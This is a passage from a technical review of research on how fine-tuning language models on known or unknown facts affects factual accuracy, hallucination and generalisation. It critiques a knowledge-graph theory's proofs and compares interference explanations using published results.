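The two test sets are similarly difficult. By the SliCK labels, 35% of the 5,848 questions on unseen relations were Unknown to the original model and 25% were HighlyKnown, compared with 33% and 24% of the questions on training relations. A difference in accuracy between the sets is therefore more likely to come from fine-tuning than from harder questions.

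The researchers fitted their linear formula to both sets. On the training relations, accuracy starts from 36.9%, rises by up to 7.3 points as the model learns known facts and falls by up to 8.3 as it learns unknown ones. On the unseen relations, both effects are less than half as large:

$$36.2 + 3.2\,\frac{N_k}{N} - 3.0\,\frac{N_u}{N}$$

*N*ₖ and *N*ᵤ are again the numbers of known and unknown training facts the model has learned, out of *N*. This version accounts for 95% of the variation in accuracy instead of 86%.

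Suppose half of the training facts are known and half unknown, and partway through training the model has learned 90% of the known half and 20% of the unknown half. Then *N*ₖ/*N* is 0.45 and *N*ᵤ/*N* is 0.10. Predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.8 = 39.4% on the training relations and 36.2 + 1.4 − 0.3 = 37.3% on the unseen ones. If training continues until the model has learned everything, predicted accuracy falls by 3 points to 36.4% on the training relations and by 1 point to 36.3% on the unseen ones.

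| Facts the model has learned | Training relations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|
| A whole set of known facts | 44.2 | 39.4 |
| Mixed set, partway through | 39.4 | 37.3 |
| Mixed set, all of it | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| A whole set of unknown facts | 28.6 | 33.2 |

The predicted gap between the top and bottom rows shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.2. Moving to unseen relations lowers accuracy for a model tuned on known facts and raises it for one tuned on unknown facts. The averages in Gong and colleagues' experiment moved in the same directions, but by smaller amounts for the models tuned on known facts.

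The formula predicts differences better than exact scores. For a mixture in which half the facts were unknown, the measured accuracies on the training relations were 2 to 4 points higher than the predictions in the example. The measured drops still support the main result. The largest was about 14 points on the training relations and 6 on the unseen ones. On the unseen relations, as on the training relations, unknown facts lowered accuracy mostly after the model had learned them.

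A developer can therefore lower a model's accuracy on questions about founders by training it on unfamiliar facts about locations. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a general habit of giving answers its stored knowledge does not support. That would explain why the harm spreads to other kinds of questions, but the regression does not test it against other explanations.

### Why coverage can matter more than distance

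In an experiment with invented biographies, Dang and colleagues found that training on unknown facts about one attribute of a group of people lowered accuracy more on questions about the real world than on questions about those people's other attributes. The opposite would be expected if distance from the unknown facts alone determined the damage. Each copy of the model that trained on unknown facts about one attribute still trained on known facts about the other three, and the baseline trained only on known facts.

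The real-world test had 1,000 EntityQuestions items, spread about equally over the relations. The researchers kept only facts in the HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown categories. Each cell gives the baseline's accuracy in per cent, then that of the copy with the unknown attribute.

| Attribute with only unknown facts | That attribute | Average of the other three | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|
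| Birth year | 54.9 → 25.2 | 53.7 → 52.0 | 19.9 → 17.9 |
| Death year | 65.0 → 32.2 | 50.3 → 48.6 | 19.9 → 16.8 |
| Field of study | 51.9 → 24.4 | 54.7 → 53.7 | 19.9 → 16.5 |
| University | 44.2 → 17.9 | 57.3 → 55.7 | 19.9 → 14.3 |

On average, accuracy fell by 29 points on the affected attribute, 1.5 points on the other attributes and 3.5 points on the real-world questions. As a share of baseline accuracy, these drops were 54%, 3% and 18%. The gap between the last two is wider in relative terms because baseline accuracy on the real-world questions was so low.

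Dang and colleagues attribute the small loss on the other attributes to their coverage in training. While the model learned unknown birth years, for example, it kept practising recall of known universities, but it had no such practice with real-world relations such as capitals or record labels. Their earlier finding supports this explanation, since deleting the remaining known facts about an attribute made the damage worse. A more direct test would remove one of the unaffected attributes from training and check whether accuracy on it then falls as much as accuracy on the real-world questions.

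The baseline's 19.9% is surprisingly low, since the test contained only facts that few-shot prompts could elicit. Training on known biographical facts evidently did not enable the model to answer most of these questions without examples. The extra pre-training on invented biographies may have done some damage, or the model may have lacked practice with the question templates. It is impossible to tell without the original model's score on the same questions, also asked without examples.

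The pattern also appears in other models and with real training facts. The table gives the average drop in accuracy as a percentage of the baseline's accuracy.

| Model and length of training | Same type of fact | Other types in training | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 1 epoch | 51.9 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 3 epochs | 54.3 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 5 epochs | 53.5 | 1.8 | 13.8 |
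| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 20 epochs | 48.5 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.8 | 1.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B, 1 epoch | 80.6 | 2.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, 1 epoch | 74.0 | 2.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, real training facts | 36.9 | 3.3 | 6.9 |

The real-world losses vary widely depending on which attribute is unknown, so differences between rows in that column mean little. In every row, real-world questions lost more accuracy than the covered types, though the two losses are almost equal in the 20-epoch run. Coverage may offer less protection when training continues for that long.

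The last row comes from a repeat of the experiment with capitals, occupations, headquarters and languages as the four types. Its real-world test also includes questions on those relations, so some of the 6.9% loss is on the altered relation itself.

Training on known facts can also improve accuracy on relations those facts don't cover. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts of all four types and saved a small set of known facts for the end. When these made up 20% of the training data, accuracy on the real-world questions slightly exceeded that of the baseline trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same facts into the rest of the training data worked less well. When the known facts at the end left out one attribute entirely, accuracy on that attribute still recovered substantially. Developers who can't cover every topic could therefore still benefit from ending training with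 facts the model already knows.

### More topics and closer topics

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of training topics and their closeness to the test topics. It used preference training instead of supervised fine-tuning. The model produces several answers to a question, an automatic checker marks each sentence as right or wrong, and training makes the most accurate answer more probable and the least accurate one less probable. Training skips wrong sentences in the more accurate answer and right sentences in the less accurate one, to avoid making errors more probable or correct statements less probable.

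In this study, a topic is usually the person or thing a question is about. The full training set had 2,682 topics with three questions each, and the 177 test questions covered other topics. The checker judged 49.2% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's sentences correct before training.

| Training topics | Questions per topic | Total questions | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 894 | 3 | 2,682 | 65.0 |
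| 2,682 | 1 | 2,682 | 69.0 |
| 1,788 | 3 | 5,364 | 71.6 |
| 2,682 | 2 | 5,364 | 73.0 |
| 2,682 | 3 | 8,046 | 77.5 |

Spreading the same number of training questions over more topics raised the score by 4.0 points for the smaller sets and 1.5 points for the larger ones. Part of this gain may occur only because a broader training set is more likely to include something similar to each test topic.

To test the effect of closeness, Gu and colleagues divided the training topics into a group near the test topics and a group far from them, then trained a separate model on each. When they measured distance with Llama's own embeddings, the model trained on the near group scored 73.4% and the one trained on the far group scored 68.9%. With a general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI, the scores were 72.2% and 71.3%, a difference hardly larger than the 0.6 points between two randomly chosen groups.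 For a second language model, InternLM2-7B, the difference was also largest, at 2.4 points, when its own embeddings defined the groups.

Plotting accuracy against similarity scores from a separate embedding model can mislead, because two topics that are far apart in that model's embeddings may be close in the language model's own representation, or the other way round. Readers might make such a plot from the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scores that Gong and colleagues report. The evidence is limited to two language models and a small test set, but repeating a distance analysis with the tested model's own embeddings would take little compute.

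Gu and colleagues also tested the trained Llama model on writing biographies, a task outside its training data. They used FactScore, which splits a text into individual facts and checks each one. The share of correct facts rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. On the familiar type of question, the FactScore result rose less, from 19.4% to 25.6%. The larger gain of 28 points on familiar questions was measured with the checker that had also chosen the training examples, so it probably overstates the improvement.

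The biography score rose because the model wrote less and left out mostly incorrect facts, not because it recalled more. The average number of correct facts in a biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2, while the number of incorrect facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2. Leaving out errors is useful to readers, but it would not raise the model's score on a closed-book test that requires one answer to each question.

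Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, applied five preference-training methods to two Llama models, using only biographies of famous people. Most of the methods made new biographies more accurate, but accuracy on three other kinds of questions rose slightly at best and fell by 8.47% at worst. Llama-3-8B-Instruct became less accurate on short factual questions, such as which languages Mila Kunis spoke as a child, and on questions with false premises. Its scores on open-ended explanations rose slightly.

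Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to training that barely changed the models' behaviour outside biographies. They compared the models' word choices before and after training and found less than a third as many changes in open-ended explanations as in biographies. Such small changes are a better explanation for scores that don't improve than for scores that fall. One model did get worse on short factual questions, but the comparison covered only the explanations, where scores had risen slightly. Adding about 2,000 examples that asked whether a single fact was true raised scores by 3.45% on average across familiar and unfamiliar datasets, which suggests that the form of the training examples was part of the problem.

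*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found more transfer between biographies, plots and medical text. Mistral and Llama 2 models trained to be more factual in one of these domains also became more factual in the other two, though training in the test domain worked better. The training texts differed in length, so the results can't be used to rank the domains by how well they transfer.

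### Domain-tuned models before and after training

Developers often fine-tune a chat model on specialist facts and then let people use it for other topics too. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) measured the side effects in three small models. They trained each model on 9,600 questions about recent biomedical articles and, separately, on 9,600 questions about energy and engineering. The biomedical articles appeared after the models' release, so most of these facts should have been new to the models. The table gives the average change over the six combinations of model and domain.

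| Test | What it measures | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | −44.9 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | −28.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning | −36.0 |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | −30.5 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | −0.4 |

The first four tests require the model to write out an answer, while for MMLU the researchers only compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. The models had learned to answer briefly because the training answers were only about 30 tokens long. The median reply to the IFEval prompts shrank from 190 words to 20. One model was asked to write a letter to a friend, in lower case, about going to vote, and it replied with a single eight-word sentence that included a capital letter. On BIG-Bench Hard, the scoring program could not extract an answer from 45% of replies, up from 6%.

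These losses do not show that the models forgot facts about other domains, because none of the four tests with large losses is a closed-book test of facts. MMLU, which does include factual questions, barely changed. The study supports the earlier finding that narrow fine-tuning can leave MMLU scores intact, but it also shows that intact scores guarantee little about the answers users receive. A test of written answers to factual questions from other domains would measure whether those answers become less accurate.

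Most of the damage was also avoidable. Shi and colleagues had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions before training, then kept the fine-tuned model's word probabilities on those answers close to the original's during training. This reduced the average decline over the five tests from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts just as well. Applying the same constraint to the specialist answers instead reduced the decline only to 20.6 points. As in the biography experiment, the models kept the behaviour that remained part of their training.

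Fine-tuned models can also fail on questions within their training topic. Porwal and colleagues tested their fine-tuned Llama-2 model on the names of functions in the software library it was trained on. The model could describe 20 of 23 functions whose names made their purpose clear, but only 3 of 16 whose names did not. When given descriptions of those three, it could not name any of them. On these questions as a whole, it did far worse than on its ordinary test set, where it got about 80% right.

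The format of the training questions can also affect scores on unrelated tests. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model to reproduce the spread of people's answers to questions. Training on multiple-choice opinion polls lowered its MMLU scores in almost all of the subjects shown, while training on open questions from the game show *Family Feud* raised them. Jo suspects that the polls disrupted the model's use of answer letters. The two datasets also differ in subject matter, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of format.

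*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compared the parameter changes produced by fine-tuning on different domains. These changes, calculated by subtracting the original parameters from the fine-tuned ones, had cosine similarities near zero between domains. The study also found that gains in one domain did not carry over well to others. The near-zero similarity fits that result, but it does not rule out harm to accuracy in other domains, because two changes in unrelated directions can still affect the same answers.

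### Separating distance from difficulty

Accuracy can fall on a new topic because fine-tuning helps less there, or simply because the model knew less about the topic to begin with. The two causes can be separated by sorting the test questions into groups according to how well the original model knew the answers. Let group *g* make up a share *w* of the familiar test set and *w*′ of the unfamiliar one, and let the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the group be *a* and *a*′. The total change in accuracy is then

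$$A' - A = \sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,a_g + \sum_g w'_g\,(a'_g - a_g).$$

The first sum is the effect of a harder or easier mix of questions. The second is the change in accuracy on questions that the original model answered about equally well.

*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* provides the numbers for this calculation. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models for one epoch on 1,920 EntityQuestions items from 10 location topics, then tested them on those topics and on the other 14. They sorted facts into five groups by how often the original model completed them correctly: never, or up to a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the time. Their averages weight each group equally. Weighting the 8-billion-parameter model's results by the number of questions in each group instead gives the following accuracies in per cent and changes in percentage points.

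| Training facts | Location topics | Other topics | Change from harder questions | Change at equal knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a quarter to half of the time | 44.4 | 30.3 | −9.1 | −5.0 |
| Never correct | 31.4 | 24.3 | −7.6 | +0.6 |

The first model's accuracy was 14 points lower on topics outside its training, but nearly two thirds of that drop came from the questions being harder. The second model's accuracy fell only because the questions were harder, and on questions of equal difficulty it did slightly better outside its training topics. A graph of raw accuracy against distance from the training topics would show both models getting worse, which would be misleading for the second.

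Most of the first model's remaining 5-point loss came from facts that the original model completed correctly at most a quarter of the time. On these facts, the first model scored 36.6% for location topics and 25.0% for other topics, while the second model scored about 16% on both. Training on locations had helped the first model recall weakly stored locations, but only part of that improvement carried over to other topics.

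With the groups weighted equally, the gap between these two models shrank from 12.1 points to 7.5. For the 70-billion-parameter version it shrank from 14.2 to 4.8, mainly because the model trained on unknown facts scored 52.9% on other topics, compared with 40.8% on locations. The better-trained model also scored 2.8 points higher on the other topics, so the remaining location questions were probably a little harder for this model in ways the five groups did not capture.

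Equal weighting therefore removes most of the difference in difficulty, but it may not remove all of it, because a group such as "up to a quarter of the time" is broad and one test set may have more facts near its lower end. Still, the adjusted results agree with the regression on PaLM 2. At equal difficulty, accuracy falls with distance from the original topics when training had improved accuracy on those topics, and it can rise when training had lowered it.

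Without such an adjustment, the lower PopQA scores in Gong and colleagues' experiment are hard to interpret. The 8-point fall for their known-tuned models at early stopping could come from lost practice, more obscure subjects or both. Labelling the test questions by how often each original model could answer them would separate these causes without further fine-tuning.

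## The knowledge-graph explanation of the shrinking gap

Gong and colleagues explain the factuality gap by treating a model's knowledge as a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. In their theory, a known fact has more neighbours than an unknown one, so learning it helps with more test questions. This advantage fades as the questions move away from the training data. The theory correctly predicts that the gap shrinks, but its two main proofs are seriously incomplete, and a rival theory based on attention explains the gap without relying on neighbours.

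### Nodes, edges and neighbours

Each relation has its own graph. The points, called nodes, are entities such as people, places and countries. A line, or edge, from a subject to an answer means the model correctly answers the question about that subject. In the location graph, an edge from Lyon to France means the model answers "France" when asked where Lyon is. Two entities are neighbours if their embeddings inside the language model are less than a small distance ε apart.

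The first result is a lemma used in the later proofs. According to the lemma, when a model learns a fact, the subject's neighbours also gain edges to the answer or to one of the answer's neighbours, so one fact can add several edges.

Suppose that Lyon's neighbours are Lille and Brussels, and that Belgium is a neighbour of France. Training on the known fact that Lyon is in France could then add three edges: Lyon to France, Lille to France and Brussels to Belgium. Benedict, the obscure place in Hubbard County, may have no neighbours, and the county may have none either. Training on the unknown fact that Benedict is in Hubbard County would then add only one edge. If the test asks about Lille and Brussels, only the model trained on the Lyon fact benefits.

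### How learning one fact can affect another

The proof of the lemma uses a language model with a single layer, which reads a question as two tokens, a subject *s* and a relation *r*. The layer gives them attention weights $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_r$ and combines what it reads from each. One training step on the answer *a* changes what the layer reads from any other entity *i* by

$$\Delta v_i = \eta\,\big[\alpha_s\,(e_s \cdot e_i) + \alpha_r\,(e_r \cdot e_i)\big]\,g,$$

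where *e* stands for an embedding, *η* is the size of the step and *g* is the direction that makes *a* more probable. (The published proof adds the gradient where it should subtract it, but this slip doesn't affect the conclusion.) The second term is small if the relation's embedding is unlike the entity's. By the first term, an entity whose cosine similarity to Lyon is 0.9 gets 90% of the push that Lyon itself gets, and one at 0.3 gets 30%.

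Some spread is therefore unavoidable in such a layer. But the push weakens gradually, with no cut-off at ε, and may be too weak to change the model's answer. It also points towards France for every neighbour, including Brussels. The lemma places the new answer for Brussels in the neighbourhood of France, which contains both France and the correct answer, Belgium. The later theorems still count every added edge as a correct answer.

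Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this kind of spread directly. They took a relation from the models' pre-training data, such as the continent of each place, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They then trained the models on the labels of some places, without explaining the rule, and asked about others. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should answer "crab" for Munich. Across 70 relations, models did this better when a simple linear classifier could predict the original answer from their internal representation of the subject. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of the 11 models.

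Learning one fact can thus help with another. But the labels were new to the models, so these were unknown facts that added many edges, which the knowledge-graph explanation does not predict. Overall similarity between subjects was not the best predictor of the spread either. When models chose a wrong label, that label was more often among the classifier's top three answers than it was the majority label among the five most similar training subjects, though this comparison counted three labels from the classifier and only one from the neighbours. The design also favoured spread because every label belonged to at least five subjects, whereas a question about someone's spouse rarely shares its answer with another question.

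Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, chose facts that are hard to infer from similar subjects. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match 400 biological terms with catalogue numbers, such as GO:0005739 for mitochondrion. Of 379 other terms that the original model had got wrong, only 22 became correct at any point in 20 epochs. The model had occasionally produced the right number for most of these 22 before training. It also lost, at some point, 24 of the 43 matches it had originally got right. The lemma cannot represent such losses because it only adds edges.

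Spread is an assumption about training that a graph model can leave out. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) also represents facts as connections between entities, but there training adds only the connections that the text states. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses the same rule. Under this rule, no fact could add more than one connection, and known facts would have no advantage from their neighbours.

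### The first theorem: more edges, larger gap

If $|E_k|$ and $|E_u|$ are the numbers of edges after training on known and unknown facts, and $|V|$ is the number of entities, the first theorem gives the expected gap, as a share of the test questions, as

$$\frac{|E_k| - |E_u|}{|V|^2}.$$

The gap is therefore proportional to the difference in edge counts.

Gong and colleagues base their argument that known facts add more edges on the few-shot prompts they used for labelling. If a solved example has a subject similar to the new one, attention should process the two similarly and lead the model to a similar answer. They infer that a fact the model gets right with these prompts usually has many neighbours. This doesn't follow, because a model that has stored a fact, such as who founded Science of Mind, can answer correctly without an example about a similar movement. The labelling also used only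 ten sets of four examples for each relation, so most known facts probably had no close match among them.

Some independent evidence suggests that language models know well-connected entities better. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge*, asked five language models whether statements from five databases were true. The models tended to recognise a larger share of the facts about entities with more connections in a database. But these connections are facts about the entity, not similarities between embeddings, and well-connected entities may simply appear more often in pre-training text. Embeddings of the entities' descriptions did not consistently improve predictions of how well a model knew those entities.

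Sahu and colleagues also found that connected entities tend to be about equally well known. If the same is true of neighbours in the embedding space, the neighbours of a known fact often have their edges already, so training on that fact adds fewer new ones.

The last step of the proof converts edges into accuracy by assuming that every possible pair of subject and answer is equally likely to have an edge. The resulting accuracy gap is far smaller than the observed one. If a relation has 2,000 training facts about different subjects, and each known fact adds three edges while each unknown fact adds one, the difference is 4,000 edges out of at least 4 million possible pairs. That gives a gap of at most 0.1 percentage points, while the observed in-domain gap is about 12 points.

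If the edges are spread evenly, distance from the training facts also makes no difference. Training on the fact about Lyon would be as likely to help with a question about bromine as with one about Lille. The second theorem requires edges to be concentrated around the training facts, so the two theorems cannot both describe the same graph.

### The second theorem: less similarity, smaller gap

The second theorem concerns the mean pairwise cosine γ between test and training entities. As γ falls, the gap is supposed to shrink, reaching zero when γ does. The proof has four steps:

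1. **Turn distance into similarity.** The squared distance between two unit embeddings is 2 minus twice their cosine. Two entities are therefore neighbours if their cosine is above the threshold τ = 1 − ε²/2. For ε = 0.5, the threshold is 0.875.
2. **Limit the share of neighbours.** By Markov's inequality, if people in a room have £10 each on average, at most a tenth of them can have £100 or more. In the same way, at most a share γ/τ of subject pairs can have a cosine above τ.
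3. **Do the same for answers.** A training fact helps with a test question only if the two subjects are neighbours and the two answers are too. Treating these as independent events, Gong and colleagues multiply the limits and get (γ/τ)².
4. **Subtract.** They multiply this factor by $D_k$ for known facts and by $D_u$ for unknown facts, and conclude that the gap is at most $(\gamma/\tau)^2 (D_k - D_u)$.

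Markov's inequality holds only for quantities that are never negative, and cosines can be negative. Suppose that half of the subject pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other half −0.8. The mean is 0.1, so with a threshold of 0.875 the formula allows at most 11% of pairs to be neighbours, but half are. Adding 1 to every cosine makes the inequality valid and gives a limit of (1 + γ)/(1 + τ). With γ at zero and τ near 1, this is about a half, or a quarter after squaring, so the gap no longer has to vanish. The original formula could be roughly right if strongly negative cosines are rare in practice, but the proof doesn't establish that.

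The independence assumption is harder to defend. People with Norwegian names tend to have been born in Norwegian towns, so similar subjects often have similar answers. If 20% of subject pairs and 20% of answer pairs are neighbours, independence implies that both pairs are neighbours in 4% of cases, but the true figure could be as high as 20%. Without the assumption, the limit is γ/τ rather than (γ/τ)². The assumption also undermines the rest of the theory, because if similar subjects did not tend to have similar answers, the push from Lyon would mostly move its neighbours towards wrong answers.

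The proof is wrong to subtract one upper limit from the other. If the known-tuned model gains at most 30 correct answers and the unknown-tuned model at most 10, the gap can be as large as 30, because the second model may gain none, but the proof would limit it to 20. A valid version keeps only the known-tuned model's limit, $(\gamma/\tau)^2 D_k$, which still reaches zero when γ does. Gong and colleagues do not define $D_k$ and $D_u$ in the proof. If they are the numbers of training facts, they are equal in the experiments, so the theorem implies no gap at any distance. They have to be counts of edges for the result to make sense.

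Even if every step were repaired, the factor would still not depend on the relation, although each relation has its own graph and the near-domain tests differ from the training data mostly in their relations. The theorem would therefore treat a question about a person's birthplace the same as one about that person's record label if the answers were equally similar to the training answers.

The factor also applies to a single training fact, but a test question can benefit from any of them. Even at MMLU's level of similarity, the limit would allow more than 8,000 of the 28,337 known facts to help with each question. Most questions could therefore have at least one helpful neighbour even when average similarity is low.

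### Predicted and observed gaps

Gong and colleagues do not estimate the threshold τ. If τ is near 1, the factor is the square of the similarity score. The table compares this square with the observed gaps for all four models trained on EntityQuestions, expressed as fractions of their average in-domain gap.

| Test set | Similarity | Predicted factor | Observed at early stopping | Observed at convergence |
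|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other relations | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| PopQA | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| MMLU | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At convergence, the observed fractions fall in the predicted order. They are also lower than the predicted factors, which is consistent with the formula giving an upper limit. As a forecast, the formula is too high everywhere. For MMLU at convergence, it would give a gap of about 4.3 points, but there was no gap.

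The matching order is weak support for the theory, because any formula in which the gap shrinks as similarity decreases would produce the same order. At early stopping, the order of the two near-domain sets is very slightly reversed, and the gap on MMLU may have vanished because of that test's format or prompt.

A threshold of 0.8 would put both near-domain factors above 1 and so rule nothing out. A threshold near 1 gives the lowest limits, but then only entities with almost identical embeddings are neighbours. A known fact would usually add one edge, just like an unknown fact, so there would be no gap to shrink.

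The experiment also measured similarity differently from the theorem. The theorem compares subjects with subjects and answers with answers, using the language model's own embeddings. The experiment compared whole questions, including their shared wording, using a separate embedding model. By the theorem's measure, PopQA's people and places might be as close to the training entities as the in-domain ones are, in which case the theory would predict no decline on PopQA.

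Gong and colleagues assume that the external scores approximate the internal ones. Experiments by Gu and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because closeness to the training topics mattered much more when they measured it with the tested model's own embeddings. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that they derived the framework from their observations. Its fit to those observations is therefore little evidence that it is correct. They concede that it may not be fully general and that it does not fully explain the results on MMLU or on WikiBios, a biography-writing task.

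### Losses and few-shot prompts

Fine-tuning can make a model forget facts it knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports that accuracy on held-out known facts fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown ones. The graph theory's proofs describe only gains, with unknown facts adding fewer edges than known facts. The theory can therefore explain a gap between two models that both improve, but not one that opens because the model tuned on unknown facts gets worse.

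The one-layer model also lacks feed-forward layers, which seem to matter most for storing new facts in a real model. Real models alternate these layers, which process each token separately, with attention layers. When the same researchers trained only the attention layers, the model learned 1% of the unknown training facts. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, it learned 94%. The model in Gong and colleagues' proof does have attention, but its embeddings are fixed.

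Gong and colleagues also use the graph to explain few-shot prompts. They treat the examples as temporary edges. The known-tuned model already has more of these edges, so the unknown-tuned model gains more and the gap narrows. This fits most of their EntityQuestions results. But in this account extra edges can never lower accuracy, and the examples did lower it for the known-tuned Mistral model. The proof also implies that the gap must narrow, but it widened for the base Llama model trained on MMLU.

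### A rival explanation without neighbours

Ghosal and colleagues' theory of attention does not depend on neighbours. All embeddings in their one-layer model are at right angles to one another, so the cosine between any two different entities is zero. Training on weakly stored facts still lowers accuracy, because attention shifts to the relation word.

This simple model has the opposite weakness, because it predicts no gap on any new relation, whereas the observed gap only halved. The relation words are also at right angles, so training on birthplaces would not change attention on questions about founders. In a real model, relations with similar wording or meaning could share part of the shift in attention, which would give an intermediate result.

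Researchers could tell the two theories apart with answers that Gong and colleagues have already collected. They would use the language model's own embeddings to group the in-domain questions for one relation by how close their subjects and answers are to known training facts. If the graph theory is right, the gap should be concentrated in the questions closest to those facts. If attention to the relation word is responsible, the gap should be similar in every group, provided the groups contain equally well-known subjects.

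## Interference between similar facts

The knowledge-graph model cannot explain why fine-tuning makes a language model lose correct answers, because it only allows answers to be added. A rival explanation is interference. A language model stores new facts in the same parameters as old ones, so learning a new fact also disturbs old facts whose subjects have similar internal representations. If interference is the main cause of the harm from unknown facts, the harm should fade as test questions become less similar to the training questions. Two sets of experiments support this prediction, but their results differ on whether the similarity that matters is in the names in the questions or in the words around them.

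### Invented places and random identifiers

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues taught a small Qwen 2.5 model new facts that all answered the question "Which country is [E] located in?", varying only the subject. Some subjects were invented names made by splitting real place names into tokens and recombining the pieces, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They assigned each subject a real country at random, with about the same number of subjects per country.

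The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000 new facts, and the model learned every set completely. The researchers measured how far accuracy on known facts left out of training had fallen from its peak. With invented names, accuracy fell by several points even in the small sets and by 39 points at a million facts. The drop with identifiers was between 0 and 4 points at every size.

At a million facts, the researchers also replaced the real countries used as answers with invented country names or random labels. This made little difference. With all three types of answer, the loss was 38 to 41 points for facts about invented place names and about 4 points for facts about identifiers.

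These results count against two other explanations. One is that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. But training rewarded the model equally for answering questions it could not have known, whether the subjects were names or identifiers. The other is that the model runs out of room and has to overwrite old facts. But identifiers should take up at least as much room as names, and training on them did little damage.

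By a rough calculation, the model is also unlikely to be short of capacity. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits of information, so a million such facts contain about 8 million bits. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho et al., 2026) estimates the capacity of modern language models at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is at least 3 billion bits for this model. Capacity did matter for a model with only 6 million parameters that Marek and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish. It could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A nearly full model might have trouble storing even a few million more bits, but that would not explain why names do about ten times as much damage as identifiers.

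### A graded test

Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of subject by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine similarity between the model's internal state for each kind of subject and its state for real cities. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise cities from those states, and it gave real cities an average probability of 0.91. The last column shows the accuracy lost on known facts after training on 10,000 new ones.

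| Subject of the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Classifier's probability of "city" | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Invented name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Invented name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rises with similarity at every step. The similarities come from the original model, so fine-tuning cannot have created them. The table shows similarities from the last layer, but the order is the same in all except the earliest layers. The classifier is less reliable and gives a clear order only in the last few layers.

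### From a new fact to an old one

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with an associative memory, a simple model of storage in which a subject's internal representation retrieves an answer. The representation of subject *x* is a list of numbers called its key, $k_x$. Each possible answer *y* has its own list of numbers, $u_y$.

1. **Store the facts.** The memory is a matrix *W*, the sum of $u_a k_x^\top$ over all stored pairs of subject *x* and answer *a*.
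2. **Ask a question.** The score of answer *y* for subject *x* is $u_y^\top W k_x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score.
3. **Learn a new fact.** One training step on new subject *j* with answer *a* changes the memory by $\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar u)\,k_j^\top$. Here *η* is the step size and $\bar u$ is the average of all the answer lists, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step raises the correct answer and lowers the answers the model had favoured.
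4. **Ask about an old subject.** For an old subject *h*, the score of answer *y* changes by

$$u_y^\top\, \Delta W\, k_h = \underbrace{\eta\; u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar u)}_{\text{answer term}} \times \underbrace{k_j \cdot k_h}_{\text{key overlap}}.$$

The answer term is the same for every old subject, so only the key overlap (the cosine similarity if the keys have length 1) determines which old facts receive a strong push.

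Suppose the new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece, and the old fact is that Milan is in Italy. The answer lists have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the step size is 0.25, and the model initially gives Greece and Italy a probability of 0.1 each for Bergadena. Before the step size is applied, the answer term is 0.9 for Greece and −0.1 for Italy, a difference of 1. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan have an overlap of 0.71, Greece gains 0.25 × 1 × 0.71 ≈ 0.18 on Italy in the scores for Milan. If Italy was ahead by 0.15, the model now puts Milan in Greece. With an identifier whose overlap is 0.45, Greece would gain only 0.11, and the model would still put Milan in Italy.

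With many new facts, some pushes favour Greece and others favour France or Peru, so they partly cancel. What remains behaves like random noise, and its size depends on the accumulated overlap $S_h$, the sum of the squared overlaps between the old subject and all the new ones. If $m_h$ is the lead of the correct answer before fine-tuning and *d* is the length of a key, the chance of forgetting rises as the ratio

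$$\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}$$

falls. Facts with a small lead should therefore be the easiest to lose. In a separate experiment on real facts, accuracy fell by about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts and 13 on HighlyKnown ones, as the formula predicts.

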